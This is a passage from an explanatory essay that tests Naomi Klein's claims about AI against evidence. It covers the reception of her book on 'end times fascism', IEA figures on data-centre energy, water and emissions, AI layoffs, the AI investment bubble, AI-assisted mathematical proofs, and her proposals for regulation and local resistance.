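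Klein replies that such talk is "a rationale after the fact", and she may be right about some executives. But if a bunker proves despair and an optimistic essay proves rationalisation, nothing an executive says could count against her. A better test is how companies act when protecting people costs them money, and they don't all act the same way. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain in February 2026 and banned it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. It is still building the technology Klein objects to, but a theory that groups it with Thiel and Hegseth leaves out a dispute that mattered to all of them.

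Even so, a weaker version of her claim holds up. Some very rich people accept serious damage to the world for the sake of AI, and expect to avoid the worst of it themselves. Flanders asked whether the whole thing might be a "ketamine-addled fantasy". Taylor answered that it was a response to real conditions, and pointed out that financial firms were already planning for warming beyond the Paris Agreement's limits. Such planning is good evidence that the firms expect damage, but not that they want it.

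### What reviewers made of it

Lee (2026) wrote the most critical of the reviews, *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, for the Texas Observer. She found the book too bleak and unfocused, with weak links between the anti-immigrant movements and the end-times agenda. She also thought it failed to tie its various groups to Trump and the state, which left readers unsure whom to resist. But she considered the section on AI and data centres the best support for the thesis. That seems right, because that section most clearly shows the same people behind the money, the damage and the promise of salvation.

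Other reviewers liked the book more. NPR's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas* (2026) called it "brilliant" and said it explained why some people in a burning world go looking for kindling. In *End Times Fascism*, White (2026) found it timely.

Much of the argument has been about the word "fascism". Pothast (2026), in *The end times will continue (until morale improves)*, reports that David Marchese of the New York Times spent most of his interview asking whether the word would alienate the people who need convincing. The broadcaster Piers Morgan, who hadn't read the book, told Klein that "woke" leftists were the real fascists. Klein and Taylor write in their introduction that many scholars of authoritarianism now take the term for granted, though Pothast notes that they don't name any. Pothast still defends the book and thinks the quarrel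 over the word is a way of avoiding its argument. Marchese's question still matters for Klein because her plan depends on winning over people who voted for Trump.

Klein's emphasis has also changed. In May 2025 she stressed that earlier fascists had promised their followers a peaceful life after the slaughter, while the new ones promised nothing. She credited part of this argument to Richard Seymour's book *Disaster Nationalism*. By November 2026 she was telling Alvarez that fascism "isn't new" and is capitalism's "worst mood", which returns when the system is in crisis and faces a threat from below. The two accounts are compatible, but the second relies much less on billionaires' beliefs about the end of the world, as does her remark in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power".

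## What did she say AI costs, and do the figures agree?

In the spring of 2025, Klein mentioned AI's material costs mostly in passing, when answering questions about fascism. On 20 November that year, she joined a University of British Columbia panel on the subject, "AI and the Politics of Extraction". According to the UBC Centre for Climate Justice, she and three other academics discussed AI's effect on climate justice, how to govern it and which beneficial kinds of AI to explore.

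Klein's fullest statement came three months later, in an interview for *Reframing Impact* (2026), a series that the research group AI Now Institute and its partners published before an AI summit in India. The interviewer, Alix Dunn, released more of the conversation on her own podcast, Computer Says Maybe. Klein is looser and funnier there, and describes fossil fuels powering AI slop as "slop fueling slop".

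### Electricity and water

On Democracy Now! in May 2025, Klein called AI an "energy and resource hog" and listed water, liquefied natural gas and critical minerals.

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent. AI is only part of that share, which also includes data centres that store email and stream films. But consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about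 3 per cent of world demand.

How much energy AI uses depends a lot on what people ask it to do. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Making video, or running agents that carry out long tasks on their own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total consumption has still risen.

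A global percentage also doesn't show where the burden falls. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, showed that companies were building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. The burden of water use is even more local. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used by the power stations and chip factories that supply them. This is less than 0.02% of what people draw from the world's rivers and aquifers, but it can still be a burden in a dry region with only one river.

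The emissions figures don't support what Klein told Laura Flanders in 2025, that AI is incompatible with any of the climate targets. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. Those emissions may put some companies' own targets out of reach, but they are too small to do more than make the world's targets harder to meet.

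By February 2026 she had a better version of the claim, telling the AI Now Institute that the "arms race" model was unsustainable because rival companies consume the same data and build nearly identical data centres in pursuit of the same goal. A different arrangement could avoid that waste. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the computing is duplicated, and some duplication would happen in any competitive industry.

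### The three-legged stool

In the same interview Klein described an economy standing on "a three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuels and the state. In her account, solar power had become cheaper than gas and large Asian economies were getting serious about renewables, so fossil fuel companies were panicking about their future customers. Trump could repeal climate rules and leave the Paris Agreement, but he couldn't create the new market that AI gave these companies. She said the state buys the AI, especially for its police and military. She thought Canada was about to make a similar mistake by building data centres to use up gas that Asia now wanted less.

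Gas is part of the build-out. It supplies about 26 per cent of data centres' electricity worldwide, slightly less than coal, and over 40 per cent in the United States, according to the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI. American developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants, and Kauf puts the total at 47 gigawatts. Many may never open. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

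"Lifeline" is too strong for the fossil fuel industry as a whole. The IEA studied energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not lifted them generally, because its energy demand is too small compared with the rest of the energy business. Makers of gas turbines were among the exceptions. Renewables also kept growing during the data centre boom. Solar accounted for more than 25 per cent of the growth in world energy supply in 2025 and gas for 17 per cent, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

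Technology companies are also the biggest corporate buyers of renewable power. They signed around 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for it in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The linguist Emily Bender offered a counterargument when Klein was a guest on her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in the episode *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2026). Amazon had just outbid a Washington state utility for a huge solar farm in Oregon. If clean power is scarce, a company that buys it can leave everyone else burning gas. Klein agreed and said many coal plants due to close were coming back.

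Her favourite example is Elon Musk. Most people once thought of him as a green entrepreneur, but she said he decided to power his chatbot Grok "with methane and poison a city". The city is Memphis, where campaigners counted 35 gas turbines at the data centre of his company xAI in 2025, most of them running before it had any permit. The county later approved 15. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and nearby neighbourhoods already had bad air. The city's tests that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The measurements don't support a word as strong as "poison", partly because they were poor.

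### Could AI cut emissions?

Klein told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the promise of AI solving climate change was "just silly". She said that we already have the technology, and that even green technology has a cost, so a society can't both replace fossil fuels and cover the world in data centres.

The IEA is more hopeful. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final consumption. That is equivalent to nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to using AI this way, and energy companies told the agency that they lack the digital skills. The agency also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which could cancel the saving.

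Klein and the IEA disagree less than they seem to. The savings come from things like spotting faults in a power grid or tuning an industrial process, and Klein accepts that AI has such uses. The IEA finds that energy policy and energy technology matter much more to future demand than any growth AI brings, which is very nearly what Klein has been saying since 2023.

### Jobs for robots

Klein said on Democracy Now! in May 2025 that Trump was going "all in on AI", so the jobs coming back to the United States "seem to be mainly for robots". She had told Castle in *‘We Are in a Moment of Unparalleled Peril’* that these technologies were "the greatest threat to working class people".

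US manufacturing employment fell during 2025, so she was right that the factory jobs weren't returning for Trump's voters. But the decline doesn't show that robots replaced the workers, because tariffs and weak orders can also reduce factory employment, and the AI that technology companies were spending on was mostly software for office work.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because companies don't announce it when they stop hiring graduates. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled.

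Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't show a real gain, because a laid-off designer in Chicago doesn't become an electrician in Texas, and most of the construction jobs end when the building is finished. But the pattern doesn't fit Klein's account well. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Of these workers, only those in customer service are among the people she had in mind, and the boom has so far created work for many of the others she meant.

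Her later complaint fits the evidence better. In the summer of 2026, as the newsletter Weekend Reading paraphrased her, she called AI the worst offer to the public she had ever seen under capitalism. She said the companies barely hide that they want to take people's jobs and make the education those people went into debt for worthless. This claim is about the companies' aims, so it would be true even if they failed.

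### Is there a market?

Klein told the AI Now Institute in February 2026 that "there is no market for what they have just built". She said that people love free ChatGPT and some will pay a little for it, but not enough to cover its cost, and that businesses weren't getting the efficiencies they had been promised. The companies therefore needed governments, she said. She called governments "marks", the con artist's word for victims, because they buy faulty technology for fear of being left behind. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she said people don't even want to use AI to make shopping lists.

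That last remark was wrong when she made it. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users the previous October, and its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year. More than a billion people now use AI. The large providers told the IEA that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had grown fivefold, so they were also earning more per user.

Klein made a much better point about how much money companies are betting on AI. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly data centres, and planned to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. Companies can have hundreds of millions of customers and still not earn enough to repay that. In late November 2026, Reuters reported, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial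 system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Astra Taylor had also used the word "circular" on Democracy Now! a month earlier, and compared the danger to the mortgage crash of 2008. AI may be a bubble even though there is a market for it, but Klein tends to treat evidence of a bubble as evidence that there is no market.

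She also said that government contracts were already a bailout, but the contracts so far are too small to support this. The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, about 0.2% of what the five companies invested that year. Governments can still be gullible customers. New York City's chatbot for business owners repeatedly gave out false information, and Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, proposed scrapping it to save money. When the hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 read out the story, Klein said she was adding it to her book.

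### What the proofs of 2026 change

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI's help. Both are among the best-known problems in mathematics.

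They don't refute the 2023 essay, in which Klein granted that AI could do great things in a differently organised society, but they do count against some of her later claims. She told the AI Now Institute that people generate new ideas by thinking together, and contrasted this with a "sycophant machine" and with "regurgitating things that other people have already said". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Klein had also said on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that AI "isn't getting better" at avoiding hallucinations. Six months before that, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5, when it could search the web, was about 45 per cent less likely than an older model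 to make a factual error. Klein was talking about weapons, though, and errors are still common enough to matter there.

The evidence from mathematics is mixed on her other claim, that the gains won't be shared. Anyone can read a published proof for free, but the companies own the models that find the proofs and have kept some of the strongest models for themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI started using the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

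The argument Klein has cared about most is that intelligence isn't what politics lacks, and a proof about fluids doesn't affect that argument. Intelligence may not be what science lacks either. In a September 2026 study for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Someone still has to pay for the laboratories to test them, and Klein pointed out to the AI Now Institute that governments were cutting research while they courted AI companies.

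### What she would do instead

Klein's demands in 2023 were mostly about training data. Since then she has talked more about what kinds of AI society should have and who should stop the others.

**Smaller systems.** In February 2026 she told the AI Now Institute that AI's good uses, such as medical research, running renewables efficiently and reviving endangered languages, depend on "smaller, more curated, more cared-for data sets". She didn't say who would build the systems or how small they should be. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who appeared in the same episode of Computer Says Maybe, gave a concrete example. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, made speech recognition for its own language from recordings that speakers gave willingly, and refused to license the data to an American company. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also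 supports Klein, since it learned from a database that publicly funded scientists built over decades. One listener's notes from an event Klein shared with the journalist Karen Hao in March 2026 (cambium, 2026, in *Notes*) include the point that progress doesn't require exponential scale. Some progress evidently does, since the Navier–Stokes result took a large general model and an enormous amount of computing, so giving up scale would mean giving up some discoveries.

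**Regulation.** Her most specific example, also from February 2026, was a Biden administration rule that data centres on federal land must run on renewable energy (strictly, clean energy, which includes nuclear). She told Computer Says Maybe that technology executives rebelled against "sensible regulations" like this and backed Trump. But Biden signed the order in January 2025, ten weeks after the election, so it can't have been why they backed Trump, though they did dislike Biden's earlier rules. Trump revoked the order that July. She was vaguer on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where she called for "a new kind of disarmament movement" against weapons, concentrated technology and concentrated wealth. In another Computer Says Maybe interview from early 2026, she said the left has "all kinds of fantastic plans" and already knows what to do about AI, but she didn't describe any of the plans.

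Klein called for compulsory AI labels on Democracy Now! in July 2026. This is the easiest of her proposals to turn into law, and China has required such labels since September 2025. She didn't say whether labelling should be the responsibility of the company that makes the model, the website or the person who posts the picture. This matters because someone running a free model at home can leave the label off.

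**Local resistance.** Klein told the AI Now Institute that the fight over data centres was "the most unifying struggle I have ever seen in my life", and that it brings together workers and environmentalists, and people of both parties, because they are defending a place they love. She compared it to the campaign that stopped Canada's Northern Gateway pipeline. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and found slightly more Republican than Democratic officials among the objectors. On Computer Says Maybe, Klein praised an organiser from Tucson, Arizona, who had worked with Trump voters because everyone there cares about water. Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, but the developer still went ahead with plans for the same site, outside the city's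 control. Those plans use air cooling, which saves water but takes more electricity.

Klein has said least about public ownership. During the pandemic, she said in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Naomi Klein On Entering the Tech Governance Debate* that she wished public universities had been ready "with our own technologies". Her 2020 article "Screen New Deal" asked whether the internet should be a non-profit public utility. She proposed a Green New Deal to the AI Now Institute, a public plan to leave fossil fuels behind and offer meaningful work to everyone who wants it, but she did not propose a public AI system. On Democracy Now! in October 2026, Taylor, not Klein, said that the two of them would use a crash to demand the transformation of public services. Neither that demand nor the Green New Deal settles who would own the data centres afterwards.
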